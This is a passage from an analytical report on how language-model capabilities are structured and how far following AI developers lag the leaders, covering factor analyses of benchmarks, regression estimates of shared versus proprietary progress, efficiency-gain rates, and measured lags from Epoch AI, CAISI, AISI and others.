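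He explains the change between periods by saying that developers at first all followed one recipe, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialise in reasoning, tool use or code. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell further, to 64%, for models released after September 2024. This pattern fits the rising tide argument's history well, but the samples are very small. Two groups of seven models can differ by 15 percentage points by chance, and the last group has only four models. Average scores also rose from 59% to 80% between the first two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, the real differences between them shrink, so measurement error makes up more of the remaining variation and correlations fall.

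Krakauer also argues that abilities trade off against one another once the common factor is removed, because the remaining scores had an average correlation of −0.24. Most of that negative correlation results from the calculation itself. His five benchmarks have nearly equal weights, so removing the common factor leaves residuals that sum to roughly zero for each model, and a high residual on one benchmark must be offset by low ones on others. If the residuals had equal variances, their average correlation would be −1/4. The correlations between particular benchmarks are more informative. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science stayed positively correlated, as did school arithmetic and programming, which suggests two clusters of related skills. However, his significance test did not confirm a second component.

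### One factor or several

Researchers have disagreed about the number of factors since 2023, when Ilić reported a single factor. The fuller version of that study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), used 12 tests and the 591 models left after removing near-copies from a set of nearly 4,000. It found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, and a smaller one that combined specialised knowledge with reading and writing.

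*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the results of 29 models on 27 tasks. The paper named them reasoning, comprehension and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance, although the fit was poor by the usual measures.

The two results conflict less than their different numbers of factors suggest. Ilić and Gignac used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests a structure that researchers propose in advance, and their proposed structure included a general factor. Burnell and colleagues used an exploratory method that had no general factor built in but allowed the factors it found to correlate. Their three factors correlated at between 0.22 and 0.51, so models that were good at reasoning also tended to be good at comprehension. These correlations are compatible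 with a general factor above the three.

Later studies mostly report one or two factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues found that a few factors captured most of the structure in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks.

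The ADeLe Team, whose members have developed a rival way of evaluating models, thinks we can learn little about AI in general from such counts. If every model in the table has an ability, or none does, the analysis can't find a factor for it, because the models don't differ in it. The counts therefore change as new models replace old ones, and they depend on which abilities the benchmarks cover. Adding people to the table would change them too, because most people can solve visual puzzles that many models fail, but can't answer the science questions those models get right.

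The team instead defines 18 abilities in advance, including attention, comprehension and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands. A model's profile across the 18 is then used to predict which questions it will answer correctly. For 15 models facing unfamiliar kinds of task, these predictions ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The profiles are more useful than a single score for choosing a model for a job, but they don't refute claim 1, because 18 separately defined abilities could still all rise with scale.

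### What scale itself changes

Most of these studies compare models that differ in size, data, training methods and developer all at once. To isolate scale, researchers need models that share a recipe. In 2024, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, came close to this by grouping 77 open models into 21 families, each trained in a similar way at several sizes. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance and the first three about 97%. Within a family, the relation to training compute was

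S = θ · log C + ν,

where S is a model's score on a component, C is its training compute, and the slope θ and starting level ν belong to the family. For the first component, this straight line explained over 90% of the variation within each family they examined. Families differed in how much capability they got from the same compute, but more compute raised the general component in all of them, including families trained mainly on code.

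A model family usually has only three to five sizes, and a straight line often fits so few points well, so the agreement across many families is more convincing than any single fit. Ruan and colleagues also accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from the scores of weaker models. Their main analysis excluded models further trained to follow instructions, and the study predates the reasoning models that developers now sell. The study is therefore strong evidence about scaling in that period but much weaker evidence about current training.

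Burnell and colleagues found that model size correlated positively with all three of their factors, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling. Instruction tuning, a later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests, correlated positively with reasoning (0.44) but negatively with language modelling (−0.50). With 29 models these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that scale improved all three abilities, while instruction tuning improved one and weakened another.

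Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, goes further and suspects that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. When Kearns fitted a statistical model in which size influences several abilities and those abilities influence the scores, the dominant factor disappeared. This model also predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method of Ruan and colleagues. Kearns treats size as a nuisance that hides the abilities a researcher wants to measure. But if size moves most of the scores together, claim 1 is largely right about size.

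### The "deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer that raises it gets a model that is better at all of them. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each take their own work to improve, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

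Advances in AI have sometimes been narrow and sometimes broad. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, was better than any human at Go but could not do anything else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialised systems at many language tasks that nobody had trained them for individually.

We can't use correlations between benchmark scores to distinguish a contingent world from a deep one. In a contingent world, three developers might have $20 million, $40 million and $80 million to spend. Each spends half on mathematics training and half on coding training, and the mathematics training does nothing for coding. The richest developer still has the best model in both fields and the poorest has the worst. The benchmarks therefore rank all three identically, and PCA finds a strong general component that reflects the size of their budgets. In a deep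 world, the same developers could spend everything on one general improvement and get the same benchmark scores.

In a deep world, a trailing developer that learns one general method would catch up on all tasks at once. Its lag would be about the same on every benchmark, so a single index such as the ECI would be enough to measure it. A leaked technique would also be very valuable, because it would help on every task.

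In a contingent world, each ability has its own lag. A small developer could match the leader in one field by buying the right data and expert help, but matching it everywhere would mean paying for every field. Followers would probably start with the abilities that customers ask for and public benchmarks test, so their published scores would understate how far they trail the leader on other work. Epoch AI writes that every percentage point "must be paid for", so progress would stay broad only while developers kept funding every field.

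The Claudiness component is weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, but this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised data, such as simulated work environments for particular industries, to be stronger evidence. This isn't decisive either, because training in one such environment might improve performance in many others.

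Epoch AI proposes finding an unusual benchmark that has not leaked into training data and checking whether scores on it follow the general component. They should in a deep world but not in a contingent world, where nobody would have paid for that ability. However, outsiders don't know what developers train on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias the choice of benchmark.

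Another approach is to give every model the same preparation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) gave 61 models the same training for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. Without this training, the benchmarks' rankings of the models agreed only moderately, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement. (Kendall's τ is a stricter measure than the rank correlation Epoch AI used.) The training improved agreement for every benchmark, and a single factor then described nearly the whole table of scores. A model's prediction error on text before the extra training also predicted its scores afterwards. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar effect on two sets of mathematics problems after reinforcement learning on the benchmark's own questions,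 which needs no separate training set. Much of the original disagreement therefore probably came from the models' unequal familiarity with the type of task.

This is the best evidence for something like the deep world, but it concerns what models can learn. Customers buy what models can already do, which still depends partly on preparation. A follower whose model has the same potential as the leader's remains behind on each task until it gets the training material for that task. Outsiders can usually run this kind of experiment only on open-weight models, so the results may not apply to the leading closed ones.

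Reinforcement learning experiments directly test whether training one ability improves others. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers trained models in one of four fields (mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning) and tested them in the other three. They compared guaranteed minimum accuracies, which are more cautious than ordinary scores. Nine of the twelve combinations improved on the original model. Training on mathematics helped in every other field and raised the guarantee for general reasoning by 25.9 points, but training in the other fields left mathematics performance unchanged or slightly worse.

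*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found a different asymmetry. Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics did. Rewarding only answers that a program could check soon stopped helping with open-ended tasks. The two studies differ on whether other training can improve mathematics, perhaps because they used different rewards. The second also used small models, with at most eight billion parameters. Neither result fits a purely deep or a purely contingent world. On this evidence, a follower that invests in mathematics, code or database queries can expect some improvement in general reasoning, but work on database queries is unlikely to make its models better at mathematics.

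## Regression evidence: how much of progress is shared between developers?

Developers improve their models by using more compute, adopting methods that the whole field knows, and using their own private methods. If claim 2 is right and the means of scaling are open to many developers, private methods should account for little of the progress. If they account for most of it, a rival with the same chips could stay behind indefinitely.

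Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the three with a regression, which estimates how much each factor contributes to a result while holding the others constant. (Mertens also led *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, the study of job tasks.) They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test, and most of the scores come from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. They estimated compute with a standard approximation, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

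### The equation

The regression is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 · log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + residual,

where y is the score after a correction for lucky guesses. The left side is the log-odds of the score. A model can't score above 100%, so going from 90% to 95% is a bigger achievement than going from 50% to 55%, and log-odds allow for this. Ten times as much compute adds 0.789, which takes a model from 50% to 69% or from 85% to 93%.

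The period term represents shared progress and is the same for every developer. It has one value for each of three periods: October 2022 to September 2023, October 2023 to June 2024, and July 2024 to March 2025. The developer term is the "secret sauce", a fixed bonus for each of ten major developers compared with small ones. The residual is whatever the other terms don't explain about an individual model's result, which could come from unusual fine-tuning, specialisation in one subject or an error in the data.

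Any of these bonuses can be converted into compute. A bonus of δ is worth as much as multiplying compute by M, where 0.789 · log₁₀ M = δ, so

M = 10^(δ/0.789).

The period term is 0.692 higher for the last period than for the first. A developer in early 2023 would therefore have needed 10^(0.692/0.789) = 10^0.877, or about 7.5, times as much compute as one in late 2024 to get the same score. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, this is a factor of about 3.5 a year.

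### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

The factor of 7.5 is less reliable than it looks. The period term had already reached 0.702 in the middle period, so on these estimates all the shared progress came before mid-2024. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain by the last period was only 0.307, which converts to a factor of 2.2 at that group's own return on compute, with a margin of error that includes no gain. Splitting these models in half by compute gives a factor of 1.7 for the lower-compute half and 51 for the higher-compute half.

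The makeup of the sample may explain part of this. Hobbyists and small companies often take a released model and train it a little further, and 770 models on the leaderboard derive from only 211 base models. The study assigns each derived model the training data of its base. A hobbyist who switched from an old Llama model to a more efficient new one adds to the estimate of shared progress, even though the hobbyist received Meta's finished model and not necessarily the method behind it. Major developers more often train from scratch, which could be why their shared gain looks smaller.

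The developer terms convert to factors in the same way. Mertens and colleagues give factors of 60.5 for Microsoft and 2.3 for DeepSeek, and the other developers' factors can be calculated from their coefficients.

| Developer | Compute efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically distinguishable from them (5% level)? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | Yes |
| Microsoft | 60.5× | Yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | Yes |
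| xAI | 13× | No |
| OpenAI | 10× | No |
| Anthropic | 9× | No |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | Yes |
| Google | 6× | Yes |
| Meta | 5× | No |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | No |

These large differences are good evidence that some developers have methods or data that others lack. But the evidence is weakest for the companies whose secrets matter most. OpenAI's margin of error runs from about a fifth of a small developer's efficiency to more than 500 times that efficiency. The best-supported high factors belong to Nvidia and Microsoft, whose models in the data are mainly small, efficient ones.

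Models from the same developer also differ widely. After controlling for developer and period, a model at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency performed as well as one at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times the compute. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the figure was 186 times. Some of this spread must come from errors in the compute figures, and some is deliberate, since a company may tune one model for mathematics and another for chat. Still, it suggests that a company does not apply its "secret sauce" with equal success to every model.

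Mertens and colleagues also calculated that, across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, developers at least 14% and shared progress only about 3%, which leaves nearly half to the individual models. Shared progress can still be important despite its small share, because a gain that everyone receives can't explain why two models from the same month differ.

### At the frontier and below it

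The top scorer in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 30.2%. In the last period it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6%. That is a rise of 2.5 in log-odds, which the regression divides as follows:

- 2.9 from about 5,000 times as much compute
- 0.7 from shared progress
- 0.3 from the difference between OpenAI and Meta
- −1.3 from the individual models, because GPT-4.5 scored lower than its compute and developer would predict

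Scale alone therefore accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also express scale's contribution as a share of each model's performance, and that share rose from 77% to 88%.

Below the frontier, the main change was in how much compute a model needed to reach a given score. The first model from a major developer to reach 15% in the researchers' data was Google's Flan-UL2, with about 10^23.1 FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B later did slightly better with 10^21.4, a 50-fold reduction. Using less compute lowered Minitron's score by 1.4 in log-odds. Shared progress raised it by 0.7 and Nvidia's own advantage by 0.8, so about half of the reduction in compute was available to everybody. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold, but the researchers don't split that figure into shared and developer-specific parts.

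A follower who only wants to reach a fixed level can thus wait until it takes little compute, but waiting doesn't help a follower match the leader, because the leader receives the shared gains too. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has to be ten times as efficient to match it. The table shows efficiency differences this large, though mostly among makers of small models. Epoch AI doubts that followers can save that much compute in practice. It thinks training on the leader's outputs probably shrinks a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several without closing it.

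Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and "teacher models" as part of a developer's proprietary advantage. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model of its own and training the remainder to imitate it. The 10^21.4 FLOP do not include the training of that larger model, so much of the 50-fold compute saving was available only to a developer that already had such a model. When the teacher belongs to a competitor, part of the follower's "secret sauce" comes from the competitor's work.

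### How reliable are the compute figures?

OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used for GPT-4.5. The study's figure, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, comes from Alan D. Thompson's website, LifeArchitect.ai. This figure is several times larger than the largest estimate Epoch AI had published for any model by September 2025.

An overestimate of compute would also explain the strange model term of −1.3. Taken literally, it means GPT-4.5 fell about 44 times further short of OpenAI's usual efficiency than Llama 2 70B did of Meta's. If the true compute was a tenth of the study's figure, the contribution of scale would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model term would shrink to −0.5, but scale would still account for most of the improvement.

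The estimated return on compute matters as much. For the 61 large models from major developers, ten times as much compute added 0.467, compared with 0.789 in the full sample. With the lower value, scale contributes 1.7 of the 2.5 and shared progress 0.8. Returns may really diminish at the largest scales, but noisy compute figures would also lower the estimate, and the figures are noisiest for large closed models.

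To test their reliance on LifeArchitect.ai, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models that depend on it. They report that scale still dominates. For the best remaining model, DeepSeek V3 at 73.2%, they list contributions of 1.5 from scale, 0.7 from shared progress, −0.3 from the developer and −0.7 from the model, which add up to 1.2. However, they give the total as 2.5, and the two scores imply a rise of 1.8, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

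A more serious problem is the study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10^25.8 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built by training V3 further, so V3 can't have used more than that. The study's figure is about 16 times higher, probably because the approximation counted all of V3's 671 billion parameters, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token.

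By Epoch AI's estimate, V3 used about five times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, so scale explains roughly 0.55 of the 1.8. This correction is rough, because correcting the compute figure for every model of this design would also change the estimated return on compute. As it stands, the check suggests that DeepSeek, a follower, got most of its improvement from better methods and data rather than from scale, and that its factor of 2.3 in the table is probably much too low.

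OpenAI's lead in early 2025 probably still owed more to compute than to anything else. But the shares of 77% and 88% are far too precise for these data, and followers may need less compute than those figures imply.

### Reasoning models

Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, because the data don't include the compute a model uses while answering. This removed ten models, including OpenAI's o1. When the researchers put them back, scale still contributed most to progress at the frontier, but its contribution was smaller.

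Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimated that GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, would have needed roughly ten times as much pre-training compute to match o1, a reasoning model, on GPQA and two sets of mathematics problems. (Pre-training is the main stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) In the regression, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 0.79, more than the 0.69 that all shared progress contributed in two and a half years. The benchmarks differ, so the comparison is loose, but the regression study leaves out an innovation about as large as all the progress it counts as shared.

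Reasoning also shows a limit of the equation. OpenAI had the method first, and several competitors had their own versions within months. Its effect should appear in the developer term at first and in the period term later. But the equation gives each developer one fixed number for the whole span, so a brief private advantage ends up in the residual. The regression therefore estimates how much progress was shared on average, but not how quickly private methods became common knowledge, which matters more for claim 3.

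Later research has not filled the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review, found no estimate that fully captures post-training, the later stage in which models learn to reason, because developers publish too little about the compute they use for it. It also reports that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, scale contributed less to progress at the frontier soon after the period covered by the study's data. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of the organisation's research, includes several newer pieces but no newer overall estimate.

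### How fast do methods improve?

The best-known estimate, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed to reach a given prediction error halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This is usually rounded to a threefold gain per year. The estimate is based on 231 models and covers only pre-training.

In his 2026 review, Anson Ho, who co-wrote the earlier paper, describes as a flaw its assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Mertens and colleagues address this problem by including developer terms in their regression, and their estimate of 3.5-fold a year is close to the original figure. But their estimate varies so much between groups of models that the agreement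 may be a coincidence.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithmic progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by about six each year. It measured how much capability rose with compute within three generations of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes, and then how much frontier models improved beyond what their compute could explain. On the paper's capability scale, that unexplained improvement was 0.297 a year, and each unit increase in the natural log of compute added 0.168, so the annual gain is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. The estimate excludes models known to be distilled, because they benefit from the compute used to train a larger model.

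Small errors in the return on compute have large effects on the estimated gain, because the return is in the denominator of an exponent, as in the conversion that gave 7.5. The return was 0.20 for the Llama 2 models, which gives a fourfold gain per year, and 0.12 for Llama 3.1, which gives about twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The paper also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and its central estimate for these was ninefold.

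Some of the progress these studies measure may come from something other than new methods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek V3 are almost six years apart, so a tenfold improvement each year would make the later model a million times more efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Epoch AI suggests two explanations, which have opposite implications for claim 2.

One possibility is that a few old inventions became more valuable as models grew. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from their experiments with small transformers and LSTMs, the switch to the transformer accounted for 72% of the total gain at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and data. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind published both ideas, so any developer could use them, although those with the most compute benefited most. Mertens and colleagues looked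 for the same pattern and found that the return on compute rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the increase was within the margin of error.

The other explanation is better training data, which Epoch AI thinks accounts for most of the gains. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Competitors can't get a dataset from a published paper the way they can learn about the transformer from one. To the extent that progress now comes from data, followers have to buy their own or generate it with somebody else's model.

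### Why catching up is cheaper than advancing

The highest estimates measure a different quantity, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls after some developer first reaches it. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) took scores from Artificial Analysis's index, an average of ten benchmarks, and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each score threshold, he listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and fitted a line through them. The median result across thresholds was a 16-fold reduction in compute per year. An average that gave more weight to thresholds with better data was almost 60-fold.

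| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, without reasoning models | about 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, without distilled ones | 6× (1–50×) |
| Epoch AI, best guess | All training, including post-training | 10× (2–50×) |
| Scher | Cheapest model to reach a known level | 16× to 60× |

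Scher's individual results vary enormously, from a halving in one year of the compute needed to reach one capability threshold to a 30,000-fold reduction for another. The 30,000-fold estimate starts from xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released a model in the same capability range that used an estimated tenth as much. The field's methods are very unlikely to have improved tenfold in that week.

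Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that a few wasteful models like this one were driving the results. Scher recalculated without Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model. The average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that point. He still considered the method unreliable, because its results varied widely and depended heavily on choices that shouldn't matter much. He also thought the method overestimated the speed of catching up, since developers increasingly train for popular benchmarks and reasoning models need less training compute because they use more for each answer. But he agreed that threefold was too low. Scher's central forecast for the year to September 2026 was a 20-fold reduction, and Shah's was about 13-fold.

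Catching up is faster partly because of how people measure it. The first developer to reach a level usually wants the best possible model, not the cheapest way to that score, so the measurement starts from an expensive model. The follower knows that the level is achievable, which saves it from spending on approaches that may lead nowhere, and it may know something about how the leader got there. It can also train on the outputs of models already at that level, while a leader has no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI points out that training on another model's outputs lowers the cost of existing capabilities but doesn't give a developer access to higher ones.

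Researchers who study whether AI could speed up its own development have the same difficulty with these estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated whether automated research would keep accelerating without additional chips or people. The research kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

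The time a follower needs to match a leader's current model can differ by more than a year depending on which rate is used. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the compute the leader used for that model, and its budget never grows. If the compute needed to reach a known level of capability falls threefold a year, the follower needs 25 months to match the model. At Scher's median of 16-fold it needs ten months, and at almost 60-fold about seven.

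## Measured lags between leading and following developers

The lag between a leader and a follower can be measured from release dates and test scores, while efficiency rates only suggest how long it should be. Since mid-2024, most measured lags have fallen between two and ten months. This supports claim 3, but careful estimates of the lag for the same model can still differ widely.

### How to calculate a lag

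The most common method looks back from the follower. Suppose the follower's best score on date t is O, and the researcher treats differences of up to m as ties. Then

lag = t − (first date on which a leader scored above O + m).

The alternative is to fit a line through the leaders' scores over time. If the line has the value a + b·s on date s, it passes the follower's score on date (O − a)/b, so

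lag = t − (O − a)/b.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how much the choice matters. It came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's table of ECI scores from that spring. (Scores differ slightly between Epoch AI's tables.) The table's figures lead to three answers:

- With no allowance for ties, the first leader above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.5. The lag is 153 days, or five months.
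- If differences of up to three points count as ties, Kimi K2.6 was level with every leader until 5 February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came out and scored 155.3. The lag falls to 74 days, or about two and a half months.
- A straight line through the leading scores from GPT-5 (August 2025) to GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) passes 151.6 around the beginning of October 2025. The lag is then about six and a half months.

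An allowance of three points is reasonable, because Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from three points below its score to almost eight above it. The fitted line gives a longer lag because the top score rises in steps. It stayed at about 150 from August until November, when Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5, so a look-back can't start before November. Fitting a line reduces the effect of release dates but assumes steady progress.

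The measured lag also depends on which date is used for the follower. Moonshot announced a later model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 4 November (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka found the model level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The lag was therefore 52 days at the announcement, 64 days when the weights came out, and 93 days when Raschka published his figures on 3 December. A lag is shortest on the day the follower is released and grows daily until a better follower appears, so averages over every day in a period are higher than averages over release days.

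### The lead among closed developers

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for almost twelve months, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The two models' scores were close, at about 127 for Claude 3 Opus and 126 for GPT-4 in Epoch AI's October 2025 table. By Epoch AI's count, the lead then changed 17 times up to June 2026, and models held it for a median of seven weeks.

Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with a score of 153.5. GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it in December, and GPT-5.3 Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro each led for a time in February. GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead in March, followed by GPT-5.5 Pro in April with 159.4. None of these later models beat the previous leader by more than 1.7 points, and Epoch AI's uncertainty interval for each model is more than ten points wide, so some of the 17 changes in the lead may be measurement error.

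Benchmarks seem barely able to separate the leading closed developers. At the end of April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Meta's Muse Spark scored within about four points of one another on the index. The top score has been rising by about 15 points a year, so four points is roughly three months of progress.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has seen equally short lags on a much harder task. In "The Last Ones", a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Both models date from April 2026. By July, four publicly released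 closed models had completed the attack, and the two best succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

Developers need months to train and test a model of this kind, so OpenAI almost certainly did not build GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview. Lags of a few weeks between closed developers more likely come from parallel work than from copying. If so, a pause by one of them would do little to slow the others.

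### Open-weight and Chinese developers

Developers that release their weights are further behind. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months from January 2023 to October 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For each score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it measured the time between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach that score, and it counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

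That average covers periods with very different lags. GPT-4 kept its lead over open models for about 14 months, until DeepSeek-V2 came within a point of it. In July 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, and by this measure there was no gap until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for 1 January to 28 May 2026.

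Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI measured the time since the best American score was no higher than that day's best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024. By the end of 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed it in January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release, according to scores in a later Epoch AI table.

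Epoch AI says the gap between the US and China closely resembles the one between closed and open models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. However, its average is seven months for the first gap and 3.5 months for the second. They differ partly because Meta's Llama models count as open but not as Chinese. The two comparisons also use different rules for ties. The open-model comparison counted Llama 3.1 405B as level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet although it scored two points less, which the one-point rule in the country comparison would not have allowed.

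The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates each model's ability from the individual tasks it solves. In its statistical model, the probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. CAISI fitted this to 35 models and 16 benchmarks, gave equal weight to five fields, and drew trend lines through the leading models of each country. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5 had eight months earlier. On CAISI's scale, 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about twelve times as high.

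The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and that its ability on cyber tasks was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber tasks.

AISI published similar figures in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, a long attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and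 September 2025. The new range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lagged by more than seven months on The Last Ones. It did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leader in cyber tasks itself.

Mozilla put the lag of open models at 4.4 months in September 2026. Raschka's figures from December use Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

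| Date | Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Time between the two groups at each ECI score; statistical ties count as equal | 3.5 months |
| End of 2025 | Chinese and US models, since 2023 (Epoch AI) | Daily look-back on the ECI; scores within one point count as equal | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models (CAISI) | Fitted ability scores and trend lines | 8 months |
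| May 2026 | Open and closed models, since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | Daily look-back on the ECI; statistical ties count as equal | 4 months |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and US models (CAISI) | Closest earlier model by fitted ability | 6 months (4 on cyber tasks) |
| July 2026 | Open and closed models on cyber tasks (AISI) | Closest earlier closed model | 4–7 months (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models (Raschka) | Look-back on the Progress Index | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
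| December 2026 | Amazon Ergo and closed models (Raschka) | Look-back on the Progress Index | 175 days at release, 177 on 3 December |

Claim 3 therefore holds for the best follower, but less clearly for followers in general, because each of these figures describes whichever follower's model was best at the time. CAISI called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, then DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June, and Kimi K3 beat it on cyber tasks in July. The top position moved among three companies, and at any given date the other two were further behind than the published lag. Amazon, which has far more money than any of them, was almost three months behind Moonshot in December.

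### A four-month lag and an eight-point gap

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 seem to contradict each other. The best closed model was on average eight points ahead of the best open one on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, the leaders would need 6.4 months to gain eight points, yet open models lagged by an average of only four months.

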